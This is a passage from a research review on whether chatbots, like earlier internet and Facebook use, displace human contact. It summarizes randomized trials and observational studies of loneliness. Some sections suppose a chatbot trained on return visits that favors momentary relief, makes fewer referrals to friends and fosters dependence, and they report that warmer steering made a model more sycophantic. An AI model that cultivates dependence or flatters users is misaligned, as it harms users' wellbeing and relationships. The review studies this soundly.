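Two further hypotheses concern who benefits most from internet use. Under the rich-get-richer hypothesis, it is people who are already sociable or well supported, because they have friends to write to and the skill to use new ways of reaching them. Under the social compensation hypothesis, it is introverts and people with little support, because they can find online what they lack nearby. People with good relationships might even lose out if they swapped close friends for acquaintances. Kiesler and colleagues compare this to a finding that cancer patients with emotionally supportive spouses could be harmed by joining a discussion group with other patients.

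The second Pittsburgh sample mostly supported the rich-get-richer account. Extraverts who used the internet more became less lonely, felt less rushed and had higher self-esteem, while introverts who used it more tended to change in the opposite direction. The evidence about social support was weaker. People who began with more support gained more in family communication and computer skills, but there were no other significant differences by initial support.

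An average can hide a split like this. If 70 people in a group of 100 gain an hour of company a week and the other 30 lose an hour and a half, the average gain is 15 minutes per person. A study that reported only this average would show a small benefit, even though 30 of the 100 users were spending less time with other people.

### Paying people to leave Facebook

Twenty years after the Pittsburgh experiment failed, a reverse version of it worked. By 2018, researchers could no longer find many Americans without internet access, but they could pay people to give up part of it. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) recruited Facebook users willing to deactivate their accounts for about $100, and paid a randomly chosen group of them to do so for the four weeks before the US midterm elections.

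Deactivating Facebook freed about an hour a day for the average person. Total time online fell, so people did not just move to other websites. They watched more television alone and spent more time with friends and family. So s was above zero for Facebook, but some of the time spent on it had replaced solitary activities.

Their well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile. The gain was real but small for an hour a day, and they also knew less about the news by the end.

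People who had left Facebook also used it much less after the experiment, when nobody was paying them to stay away, and they valued it less. Allcott and colleagues suggest that the usual measures may overstate how much Facebook benefits its users. The finding counts against treating return visits as proof of good service, because these people had been opening Facebook every day and wanted it less after a month without it.

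The experiment has limits as a test of displacement. It excluded people who would not leave Facebook for $100, and they may have been the most attached to it. It also removed Facebook from individuals while most of their friends stayed. If Tom gives up his assistant but his brother spends every evening with one, Tom may have nobody to ring. An experiment on scattered individuals can miss this, because displacement also affects the people whom users spend less time with. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, which applied a similar method to AI, has the same problem.

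### When the technology is the other party

The early internet mostly connected people to other people. Kiesler and colleagues note that in 2000, over 90% of those who went online on a typical day sent or received email. Emailing a cousin was a kind of contact with the cousin, but an hour of talking to a chatbot includes no contact with another person, because software generates the replies.

One of the likeliest reasons that the early harm faded is that the internet became more useful for friendship as more friends joined it. That reason doesn't apply to assistants, because a woman's conversations with her assistant do not bring her closer to her sister, even if her sister has one too. The other explanation could still apply, since people might rely on a chatbot heavily in the first year and then learn when it helps and when to ring someone instead.

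A chatbot can stimulate contact with other people, but that contact has to happen after the conversation. The assistant can help someone write to an estranged friend, rehearse an apology or think of somebody to invite. Referrals matter more for chatbots than they did for email, which put people in touch without anyone suggesting it. A reward for return visits could also raise s from one version of the assistant to the next, if users who see less of their friends return more often.

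Television is in some ways a better comparison than email, since neither a television nor a chatbot has a person on the other end. Unlike a television, though, a chatbot can respond when someone describes a problem, so it can meet a need that people used to take to a friend. The time budget doesn't measure this kind of displacement. Tom could spend as many hours with his brother as ever but talk only about football, having already told the assistant everything that worried him. His s would be zero, so researchers who wanted to detect the change would have to ask whom he confides in as well as how he spends his time.

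## Randomized trials of personal conversation with chatbots

If researchers randomly choose who talks to a chatbot, the groups should start out equally lonely, so a difference at the end probably comes from the chatbot. Six teams have run such trials of personal conversation, each lasting between a week and a month. One team found that chatbots relieve loneliness, another found that they make it worse, and the other four found mostly small or insignificant effects. Much of this apparent conflict comes from differences in what the teams compared the chatbot with and when they asked people how they felt.

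### Relief after each conversation

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues (2026), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, report the most favorable results. Talking to their chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. The team also varied the chatbot's manner. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI chatbot be your friend*, a chatbot instructed to be useless had no effect, a helpful but unemotional one reduced loneliness slightly, and a helpful, friendly and empathetic one reduced it most. The relief therefore depended partly on how the chatbot behaved during the 15-minute conversation.

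In another experiment, people talked to the caring chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week and reported how lonely they felt. They again felt better, but people can feel relief after every conversation without becoming less lonely over the week. Suppose the woman who quarreled with her sister scores 50 out of 100 for loneliness every evening, drops to 42 after talking to her assistant, and is back at 50 by the next evening. Researchers who ask her just before and just after each conversation will record an eight-point improvement every day, but they will find no change if they compare the evening before the first conversation with the evening after the last.

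Eight points of relief from loneliness for an evening is worth having. It also gives the user more reason to open the app again the next night than she would have if the conversations made her lastingly less lonely. A reward for return visits would therefore favor temporary relief over a lasting reduction in loneliness.

### A kind chatbot and a random classmate

Li and colleagues, in *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, tested whether the relief accumulates over time. They randomly assigned 296 first-semester students at a Canadian university to one of three daily tasks for two weeks. Some texted Sam, a chatbot the researchers had designed to behave like an ideal supportive friend. Some texted another student, chosen at random. The rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry. All three tasks took place on Discord, a messaging platform, and students in the first two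 groups had to send at least one meaningful message a day.

Loneliness fell by about 9% among the students who texted a classmate and by about 2% among those who texted the chatbot Sam, which was no better than journaling. PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* reports that students' negative moods eased immediately after they texted Sam, much as they did after texting a person. These students therefore got momentary relief but no lasting benefit, as in the example of the woman and her assistant.

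Sam expressed more empathy than the classmates did, but students were more likely to respond in kind to a person. In UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), Li suggests that this is why texting a classmate helped more, because with a chatbot "you never have the chance to give something back". That may be right, but contact outside the texts could also explain the result. The paired students met in person at the start, according to Metko, who summarized the study in a newsletter, and a classmate can also come to lunch and introduce you to other people. The trial shows that a new acquaintance was better for these students than a chatbot, but not that a text from a person does more good than the same text from a machine. Other people, such as a housebound 80-year-old, might not have a classmate to text.

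After the two weeks, the students paired with a person were the most likely to keep up the routine, followed by those with the chatbot and then those with the journal. This is one of the few results in these trials on whether people come back without being told to, and it counts against the idea that an endlessly supportive chatbot is more compelling than ordinary company. However, students may have kept answering a classmate because it would be rude to stop, a concern they would not have with Sam, the chatbot.

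### Personal conversation against ordinary life

In the largest trial, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked a random half of a large sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. The people asked to talk to an AI became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives, felt more depressed, and ate more dinners alone. According to Osmonbekov's (2026) report for Fortune, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, the trial had 12,365 participants, and those asked to talk to an AI enjoyed the conversations but spent less time in person with friends and family.

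The researchers' plan for the study, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), gave reasons to expect either benefit or harm without predicting which. Talking to an AI might help people work through their feelings and then get on better with others, or it might encourage them to dwell on their problems and make human company seem less necessary. The researchers measured loneliness with a three-item version of the UCLA scale. They measured social isolation by how many lunches and dinners people had eaten alone in the past week and how often they had met friends or relatives from outside the household. Both loneliness and isolation increased.

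These effects could be very small, because a trial this big can detect very small differences. The plan assumed that 10,000 people would start and 20% would drop out, leaving enough to reliably detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. That would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. With 12,365 people, even a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations could be statistically significant.

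The effect on people who changed their habits should be larger than the difference between the groups. Fréget and colleagues compared everyone by assigned group, whether or not they did as asked, which preserves the benefit of random assignment but dilutes the effect. Suppose 70% of the first group and 10% of the second talked to an AI about personal matters every day. The instruction would then have changed the behavior of 60 people in every 100, and a difference of 0.06 between the groups would mean an effect of about 0.10 on those 60. The instruction did raise emotional and social use of AI substantially. However, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), the trial's public registration, specifies that participants kept their own count of the days they complied, and that the researchers would never see the conversations.

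Dropout could also distort the result. If people who felt fine got bored with the daily task and quit, those who remained would look lonelier than the comparison group even if the AI had no effect. In a pilot with 1,000 people, the researchers found no sign that one group dropped out more than the other. For the main trial, they planned to check whether the results held after trimming extreme scores from whichever group retained more people.

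A harder problem is that the comparison group had no daily task. The treated group described their experiences, feelings and worries every day for a month, which might make some people feel worse even in a notebook. Louis Fréget told Fortune that AI conversations may in some cases reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving someone "slightly less inclined to go out". A group that wrote about the same subjects without an AI would have shown how much of the harm came from rumination and how much from the AI.

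The extra dinners eaten alone are still the best experimental evidence that personal conversation with an AI can displace human contact. Lost time does not easily explain them. Talking to an AI for ten minutes a day takes 70 minutes a week, and few people would cancel dinner with someone to make room for that. If the effect is more than tiny, the conversations probably changed how much people wanted company or felt they needed it.

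### Taking the assistant away

Trials can test displacement by taking an assistant away as well as by adding conversations. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* reports a trial in which 625 active ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group ended less lonely than the one-day group (estimated effect −0.10, p = 0.03). Two weeks after the 14-day group had gone back to using AI, the estimated difference was −0.16.

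About 84% of participants said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, so most were not mainly confiding in it. During the two weeks without it, participants described asking other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to the AI. Asking a colleague how to fix a spreadsheet may also lead to a more personal conversation. The trial therefore suggests that an assistant can displace human contact without discussing anyone's feelings, although participants who knew they were taking part in an AI detox may have made a special effort to be sociable.

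### The trial that changed its conclusion

The trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab is probably the best known of the six, and people have often cited it for findings its researchers no longer report. The first version of the paper was *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of talking (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, non-personal or open-ended), and they had no control group without a chatbot.

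Loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did socializing with real people. The study had no group that went without a chatbot, so neither change is strong evidence of ChatGPT's effects. Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could have caused both.

The first version also reported that, after adjusting for time spent, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent than people who typed. Those who discussed personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own topics. The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of the conditions.

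The original differences could easily have arisen by chance. The neutral voice appeared to reduce loneliness by 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4. Each way of talking had about 327 people, whose loneliness at the start had a standard deviation of 0.77 and closely predicted their loneliness at the end. By a rough calculation, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.03 points between two such groups.

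In the revised version, people who chose to use ChatGPT more still had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. In the first version, they ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But the researchers did not randomly assign how long people talked, so trouble during the month could have made some people both lonelier and keener to talk to ChatGPT.

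The trial's random assignment allows a weak test of whether longer use itself caused harm. People assigned the engaging voice talked for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for those who typed. Because assignment was random, this 40% increase came from the design of the voice rather than from users' own circumstances. If longer use were very harmful, the engaging-voice group should have ended up worse off, but it did not. The test is weak because the groups differed by only about two minutes a day, and even the heaviest user in the trial averaged only about 28 minutes.

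The trial could also have missed some early attachment. The researchers first measured emotional dependence after participants had used the chatbot for a week, so any dependence that formed during that week was included in the baseline.

### Warmth as a dose

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, everyone also talked to an AI, but the researchers controlled how strongly its replies encouraged a relationship. They found a direction in a Llama model's internal activity that corresponded to this relationship-seeking behavior, and added or subtracted it in measured amounts. They used five settings from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm), with about 400 people on each. Participants could not easily undo the setting by asking the model to be friendlier, whereas this often works when a written instruction sets the personality.

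The 2,028 UK adults who signed up were asked to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a separate randomization, half were assigned to discuss their emotional and personal lives and half to debate government policy. A third randomization determined whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 people who started, 91% took part until the end.

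In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. About half of this change came from people tiring of the warm versions, and the other half from people growing to like the cold ones. They found the two about equally helpful throughout.

Attachment, by contrast, increased. Each week, participants rated how sad they were that their conversations were over. People with a warm version were about 6 points sadder than people with a cold one, and the sadness grew over the month, particularly among those with a warm version. Most of the growth came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may reflect the approaching end as much as the four weeks of use. People also felt less and less understood by the AI. At the end, those with a warm version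 rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in the future.

Attachment peaked at about +0.5, the setting people also found most engaging, and was lower at +1, where the model's displays of emotion seem to have put people off. A company that gradually made its assistant warmer until users' ratings stopped improving would therefore end up near the setting that produced the most attachment, even if it never measured attachment. The typical commercial model from 2025 was already fairly close to that setting.

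However, raising the setting made the model more sycophantic as well as warmer. In separate tests, its sycophancy score rose from 37% at −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, so the trial can't show whether people became attached because the model was friendly or because it agreed with them.

None of this measurably changed people's social lives. The researchers combined scales of loneliness and social contact, including the Lubben scale, into one measure of social health. People with warm versions scored 0.04 standard deviations higher than people with cold ones, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.10. So using a warm version for a month rather than a cold one is unlikely to have more than slightly harmed the average person's social health. But people who discussed personal topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations.

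Memory mostly made no difference either, although participants clearly noticed it. This is a little surprising, since memory is much of what distinguishes a long-horizon assistant from a chatbot that starts each conversation afresh. But twenty short conversations don't contain much to remember, and the warm versions seemed personal even without memory.

### One extra person in 23

Kirk and colleagues also looked at each person's trend over the month, in case a minority reacted badly. They found that 23.0% liked the AI less as time went on but grew sadder about their conversations ending. They call this combination a signal of dependency formation. It was more common among people with warm versions, and the researchers expressed the difference as a number needed to harm, a figure from epidemiology:

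number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it)

For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person would show the pattern. The published odds ratio of 1.28 implies that the rate rose from roughly 21% with cold versions to 25% with warm ones. One more person would show the pattern for every 11 people who got a warm version and discussed personal topics, compared with people who got a cold version and debated policy. That corresponds to a rise from about 18% to 27%.

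One extra person in 23 would be about 43,000 people in a million users. But the estimate was only just statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from about one extra person in 12 to almost none. The result for warmth and personal topics together is considerably stronger.

The 23.0% includes everyone whose liking for the AI trended down while their sadness about the conversations ending trended up, even if each changed by only a point. It therefore doesn't show that nearly a quarter of participants were becoming dependent. Liking fell for 41% of participants and sadness rose for 68%, so about 28% would show both if the two trends were unrelated. The actual figure was lower, which means that liking and wanting tended to rise or fall together, as they do in a healthy relationship.

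The pattern also falls far short of emotional dependence as defined earlier, because it covers only part of one condition, distress when the chatbot is unavailable. The number needed to harm is better understood as the number of people needed to produce one more early warning sign.

### Why the results differ

The same change in loneliness can look like a benefit, no effect or a harm, depending on the comparison. In Li and colleagues' trial, loneliness fell by about 2% in the chatbot group, so without a comparison group, the chatbot would seem to have helped a little. But it did no better than journaling, and it left students about seven percentage points worse off than texting a classmate did. Each comparison answers a different question, and the one with texting a classmate comes closest to testing displacement. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot program in New York in which nearly 1,000 older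 adults used a chatbot and became less lonely. Unless someone followed similar people who had no chatbot, we can't tell whether their loneliness would have fallen as much without it.

The French and British trials could in principle both be right, because Kirk and colleagues compared a warm AI with a cold AI. If talking to any AI about personal matters made people slightly lonelier, both groups would have become lonelier and the comparison would have missed the effect. They also compared their participants with 1,506 others who had talked to the AI only once, and found no difference in emotional health for those who discussed personal topics. But people were not randomly assigned to the two studies, and the margin of error allows for a harm of about 0.04 standard deviations, roughly the smallest effect the French trial could have detected.

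Sample size explains some of the remaining disagreement. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to chat with a companion chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. They found no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships. People who wanted more social connection tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and the researchers think this helps explain why some participants felt more of a social effect than others. But the desire for connection was not randomly assigned, so other differences between participants could account for that pattern.

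The table shows the smallest difference each trial had an 80% chance of detecting, given the number of people it compared and assuming groups of equal size.

| Trial | What it compared personal chats or a given chatbot with | People in each group | Detectable difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréget and colleagues | Life as usual | About 6,200 | 0.05 |
| Kirk and colleagues | A colder version | About 800 | 0.14 |
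| Fang and colleagues | Another way of talking | About 330 | 0.22 |
| Li and colleagues | A classmate or a journal | About 100 | 0.40 |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Word games | About 90 | 0.41 |

Researchers can roughly halve these figures by adjusting for each person's starting score, as Kirk and colleagues did. Even with that adjustment, Guingrich and Graziano would probably have missed an effect twice as large as the one Fréget and colleagues set out to detect. Guingrich and Graziano's result therefore gives some reason to doubt that three weeks with a companion greatly changes the average person's social life, for better or worse, but almost no reason to doubt the French result.

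The trials also share a limitation that larger samples would not fix. They asked people for five to fifteen minutes a day, or one message, for at most four weeks, and most participants were ordinary adults or students who had not sought out a companion. The cases that worry people involve someone who talks to a chatbot for hours a day over many months. The trials can't show whether the effects of such heavy use would be much worse or would fade, as the harms of early internet use did.

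### No trial trained a chatbot to bring people back

These six experiments tested conversation with chatbots, while the argument about incentives concerns what happens when a developer changes the training reward. None of them trained one copy of a model to maximize return visits and another copy on something else, then compared their effects on people. The researchers steered a model toward warmth, gave it a caring personality, or used an existing product. Some of the tools that French participants chose may well have come from companies that select versions by retention, but the trial did not compare them with tools from companies that don't.

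The ChatGPT model that Fang and colleagues tested did not seem to have learned to keep people away from their friends. In the text version, another AI labeled an average of 23% of its messages as reminding people of the value of human connection, and 15% as suggesting social activities. The AI may have applied these labels too generously, and many of the assigned topics invited this sort of advice. Still, if training for retention makes such suggestions rarer, this model either had not been trained that way or the training had not worked. The lack of measurable harm from it is therefore weak evidence about the effects of a chatbot that never suggests seeing other people.

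The trials also could not measure whether people would return on their own, because the researchers told them to come back. Kirk and colleagues paid an hourly wage plus bonuses for each completed week, so the 91% who stayed to the end may have stayed for the money. Each week, participants also discussed with the AI whether to continue in the study, but the researchers are saving those results for a separate paper. The results could show whether a warmer AI is better at persuading people to return, which bears more directly on the incentive to cultivate dependence than whether people say they like the AI.

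In a direct test, researchers would train two copies of the same model, one on ratings of single replies and the other on whether people came back. They would randomly give people one copy, the other, or neither, and let those with a copy use it as much as they liked for at least six months. They would measure loneliness, social contact, how often each copy made referrals, and whom people turned to when something went wrong. If the argument is right, the copy trained on return visits should make fewer referrals, and its users should see less of their friends. If people came back to that copy more often but their friendships were no worse, the incentive would exist without causing displacement.

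The trial would need about 12,500 people in total to detect an average difference of 0.05 standard deviations between two groups. Detecting a serious but uncommon harm could take fewer. If 1% of one group and 2% of the other lost touch with a close friend, about 4,600 people in total would be enough. An ethics board might reasonably hesitate to approve a trial that trains a model to be hard to leave and then gives it to thousands of people. A company that already compares versions of its assistant by retention could learn much of the same thing by asking users of each version about their friends.

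## Observational studies of heavy use and loneliness

Few people in the trials talked to a chatbot for hours a day, and researchers could hardly ask anyone to. Observational studies can include the heaviest users because they look at people who chose their own product and how much to use it, sometimes over a year or more. A chatbot could harm those users badly without much effect on the average across all users. If it made 1% of its users lonelier by one standard deviation and left everyone else unchanged, average loneliness would rise by 0.01 standard deviations, about a fifth of the smallest difference that the large French trial could reliably detect.

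The drawback of observational studies is that people who choose to use chatbots heavily differ from those who don't. Loneliness may lead to chatbot use rather than result from it (reverse causation). Suppose 300 in 1,000 people are lonely, and 40% of the lonely people and 20% of the others start using an AI companion. Then 46% of users are lonely, compared with 24% of non-users, even if the companion has no effect on loneliness. Something else, such as an illness or a bad home life, can also cause both the loneliness and the chatbot use.

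Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August 2026. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that a third of them had used AI as a companion, and that these users were lonelier. Gallup's researchers wrote that they could not tell whether loneliness had led young people to AI, whether AI had affected their social lives, or whether other circumstances explained the link.

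Circumstances at home are a plausible third cause. Young people who had comfortable household finances, felt safe at home and got on well with a caregiver rated their lives 3.4 points higher out of 10 than those in the opposite situation, according to *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026). Fear at home may make a teenager lonely and also lead them to confide in a chatbot.

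The survey also shows that most young people who use AI as a companion have a close friend they see in person. About 93% of respondents had such a friend, so even if everyone without one used AI as a companion, roughly four in five companion users would still have a close friend. These figures are rough because Gallup did not use random samples in 14 of the 16 countries.

### Emotional use among ChatGPT's heaviest voice users

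*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's own records to compare "power users" of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode with a random sample of voice users. Anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 users by voice messages on any one day joined the power-user group and stayed in it for the rest of the study.

To protect privacy, no person read the conversations. A language model sorted more than 3 million of them using 25 classifiers, each a question about one emotional cue. Five broad classifiers checked for language about self-worth and for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, and dependence. If one of these was positive, the model applied related, narrower questions, such as whether the user had sought support or ChatGPT had called the user by a pet name.

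Phang and colleagues then looked at about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English. For most classifiers, more than half of these users showed the cue in fewer than 1% of their conversations or in none. The top tenth, about 600 people, showed it regularly, and a few of them showed it in more than half of their conversations. The researchers ranked users separately for each cue, so the top tenth was not necessarily the same people each time. Most of the heaviest voice users, then, were not using ChatGPT for emotional support, and a company would have trouble identifying those who were from hours of use alone.

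The researchers also got 4,076 replies to a survey, 1,743 from power users. Power users were slightly more likely than others to consider ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of either group did. Users who considered it a friend also showed more emotional cues in their conversations, which is some evidence that the classifiers measure something real.

Over time, emotional cues mostly became rarer or stayed about as common, though they increased for a small number of users. This is mild evidence against the idea that heavy users generally become more attached. But people entered the heavy-use group on a day of unusually heavy use, so they may have just been returning to normal. The records also contain nothing about users' lives outside ChatGPT. In the 981-person trial, which did measure loneliness, heavier users ended up lonelier, but they had also chosen how much to talk.

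### Companionship on Character.AI

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 US adults who used Character.AI, about half of them for more than a year. Participants answered six questions about their well-being, including one on loneliness, and said how many friends and relatives they could talk to about private matters. Some participants (237) also donated their chat histories. The team included Robert Kraut, who had led the Pittsburgh internet studies, and the paper later appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*.

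The researchers measured the use of chatbots for companionship in three ways. On each measure, people who used chatbots more for companionship had lower well-being than people who used them just as intensively but less for companionship.

| Measure of companionship | How common it was | Coefficient for well-being (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Named it as their main reason for use | 11.8% of users | −0.48 (−0.70 to −0.25) |
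| Described their chatbot as a friend, partner or similar | 51.0% of users | −0.32 (−0.47 to −0.17) |
| Share of donated chats that involved it | 92.9% of donors had at least one | −0.27 (−0.46 to −0.09) |

In the full survey, more intensive chatbot use was associated with higher well-being (a coefficient of 0.27), but this association did not appear among the people who donated their chats. Intensity included time spent, emotional connection to the chatbots, and their place in a person's routine, so someone who is cheerful about most things might score higher on both intensity and well-being.

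Among people who used the app mainly for companionship, well-being was about the same at any intensity of use. Among other users, more intensive use went with higher well-being, with a coefficient of 0.30. The coefficient was 0.31 lower for companionship users, which makes it about zero, so the result does not show that they felt worse the more they used the app.

Companionship users who were more willing to share personal matters with chatbots had lower well-being, with a coefficient of about −0.30, compared with 0.08 for other users. But people in distress have more to disclose, and it seems at least as likely that their troubles led to the disclosures as that the disclosures made them unhappy. Emotional distress was a topic in 60.8% of the highly personal conversations, and suicidal thoughts in 18.0%. The results for both intensity and disclosure also depend on the 133 or so people who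 named companionship as their main reason for using a chatbot. Neither result appeared when the researchers instead classified users by their own descriptions of their chatbots.

Having few confidants could be a third cause. People whose networks were one standard deviation larger were about three percentage points less likely to name companionship as their main reason. When Zhang and colleagues accounted for network size instead of intensity, the companionship coefficient shrank from −0.48 to −0.22. Because they added network size and dropped intensity at the same time, we can't say how much of the change is due to network size.

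Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness. Social network size, problematic use and neuroticism (a tendency toward worry and low mood) were among the factors that did. However, if heavy use makes people lonely by becoming problematic, controlling for problematic use could hide the effect.

### Do companions burden the isolated most?

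An AI companion might help people who have friends and burden those who don't. Someone with friends can rehearse a hard conversation with the companion before having it with their manager, and a friend can tell them if the companion's advice was bad. Someone without friends has nobody to rehearse for and little else to do in the evening, so the companion may take up more and more of their time. This resembles the rich-get-richer account of internet use.

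Experimental evidence supports the benefit to people like Ruth. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes a 2026 study in which researchers asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half used an AI to prepare for it, while the others used the AI for something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation, but an isolated person may have no such conversation to prepare for.

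But isolated people also have less human contact to lose, and the Character.AI survey gives little support to the idea that they fare worse. If they did, the gap in well-being between companionship users and others should be wider among people with small networks. Zhang and colleagues found no significant sign of this (coefficient 0.07, p = 0.51), and their data were about 6.5 times as likely under a model without such a difference. The survey still can't rule the idea out, because the confidence interval runs from −0.14 to 0.28. At the upper end, companionship use would be associated with lower well-being for a person with an average network but not for someone with a network one standard deviation larger.

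Intensity of use shows the opposite pattern. The table uses the paper's coefficients to estimate well-being for people one standard deviation above or below average in network size and intensity, compared with someone average in both.

| | Light use | Heavy use |
|---|---|---|
| Small network | −0.87 | −0.15 |
| Large network | +0.37 | +0.65 |

Heavy use was associated with higher well-being in both groups, and the difference was larger for people with small networks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that heavy chatbot use may weaken the benefits of having friends, because the well-being gap between people with large and small networks is smaller among heavy users. But the gap is smaller because isolated heavy users had higher well-being than isolated light users, while well-connected heavy users were no worse off than well-connected light users. Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness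 for vulnerable users* links intense use among people with small networks to poor well-being, which these coefficients do not support.

None of this shows that heavy use helps isolated people. The survey included only people who had used Character.AI for more than a month, so it may have missed people who quit because the app made them miserable. Elizabeth Dunn, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, told the Association for Psychological Science that nobody yet knows whether chatbots help severely lonely people.

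### Following people for a year

One way to investigate reverse causation is to survey the same people several times and see which change comes first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Dunigan Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 979 of the 2,149 people who completed at least one survey completed all four. At each survey, 26% to 30% had used chatbots socially in the past four months, which could mean asking for advice on a life decision as well as seeking company.

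Studies like this use lagged models. In its simplest form, such a model predicts isolation at one survey from isolation and chatbot use at the survey before:

later isolation = a + b × earlier isolation + c × earlier chatbot use

If c is above zero, then among people equally isolated at the first survey, those who used chatbots more were more isolated at the next. A second equation swaps the two variables to test whether isolation predicts later chatbot use. Some versions compare each person only with their own average, so that lasting differences between people don't affect the result.

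Folk and Dunn measured emotional isolation with a single question and found a link in both directions. People who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use felt more isolated four months after that. With a broader measure of social connection, less connected people still went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict less connection.

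The finding that appeared on both measures supports the incentive argument's assumption that people with weaker ties return to a chatbot more often. The other finding, that chatbots leave people more isolated, is less certain. Dunn's explanation is that feelings of isolation can change within months, while people's sense of how connected they are is more stable.

The difference could also come from measurement error. Suppose that each person's isolation never changes, chatbots have no effect on it, and more isolated people use chatbots more (a correlation of 0.3). If isolation is measured with a single rough question whose answers correlate at only 0.6 between surveys, the simple model will still estimate c at about 0.10 in standard deviation units. This happens because heavy chatbot use is partly a sign of isolation that the question failed to measure. With a better scale, whose scores correlate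 at 0.9, the false effect falls to about 0.03. Comparing each person with their own average would remove the false effect in this example, because each person's isolation is constant.

Like the time diaries of early web users, repeated surveys can't rule out a third cause that changes from one survey to the next. If depression led Tom to talk to the assistant more by June and to stop seeing his friends by October, researchers using a lagged model would attribute his isolation to the chatbot use, because that came first. Folk and Dunn checked some possible third causes. Hedrih reports that a breakup tended to reduce people's sense of connection but did not lead to more chatbot use, so breakups can't easily explain the link. Folk and Dunn did not plan these analyses in advance, and they urge caution about drawing strong conclusions.

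Average chatbot use did not change significantly over the year. We would expect it to rise if loneliness and use strongly reinforced each other in most people, so any such cycle was probably weak or confined to a minority.

### Before and after joining a Replika forum

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, studied Reddit posts instead of asking people how they felt. They identified 3,451 people who had written about "my Replika" or "my Rep", and collected their posts from the year before and the year after they first wrote in a Replika community. They compared these users with people who discussed ChatGPT and similar chatbots, people who discussed voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who did not post about AI assistants.

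The study matched Replika users with non-users who had a similar estimated chance of becoming users, then compared how much each group changed, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose loneliness appears in 4% of a Replika user's posts before the date and 6% after it, while a matched person's share rises from 4% to 5%. The estimated effect is one percentage point, because the other point of the user's increase would probably have happened anyway.

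After the date, Replika users wrote more about other people and expressed more grief, but their posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. The added grief could be healthy if the companion had helped them talk about a loss. In separate interviews with 18 users of AI companions, some described gaining social confidence, while others described relying on the companion too much or withdrawing from people.

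This method controls for lasting differences between people and for trends that affect all groups equally, but not for whatever led someone to start posting about Replika at that moment. A person might join the forum just after a bereavement, when their posts would have become sadder anyway. They might also have used Replika for months before writing about it, so the "before" period could include some use.

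The study's timing is also a problem. The researchers found these users through posts written from January 2023 onward, and Replika removed erotic roleplay that February. Some people probably joined the forum because the change upset them. Their distress would be a reaction to losing a companion, which is a real harm, but it would be weak evidence of the effects of talking to one every day.

### How much of the link comes from the chatbot

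None of these designs can give a percentage, but they differ in how much of the link they could attribute to the chatbot.

| Design | Studies | What it can attribute to the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Survey at one time | Gallup; Zhang and colleagues; Liu and colleagues | None of the gap, because reverse causation or a third cause could explain all of it |
| Usage records | Phang and colleagues | None, because they do not measure loneliness outside the chatbot |
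| Repeated surveys | Folk and Dunn | At most, the later isolation that earlier isolation does not predict |
| Matched comparison before and after | Yuan and colleagues | At most, the change beyond that of similar people who did not take up the companion |

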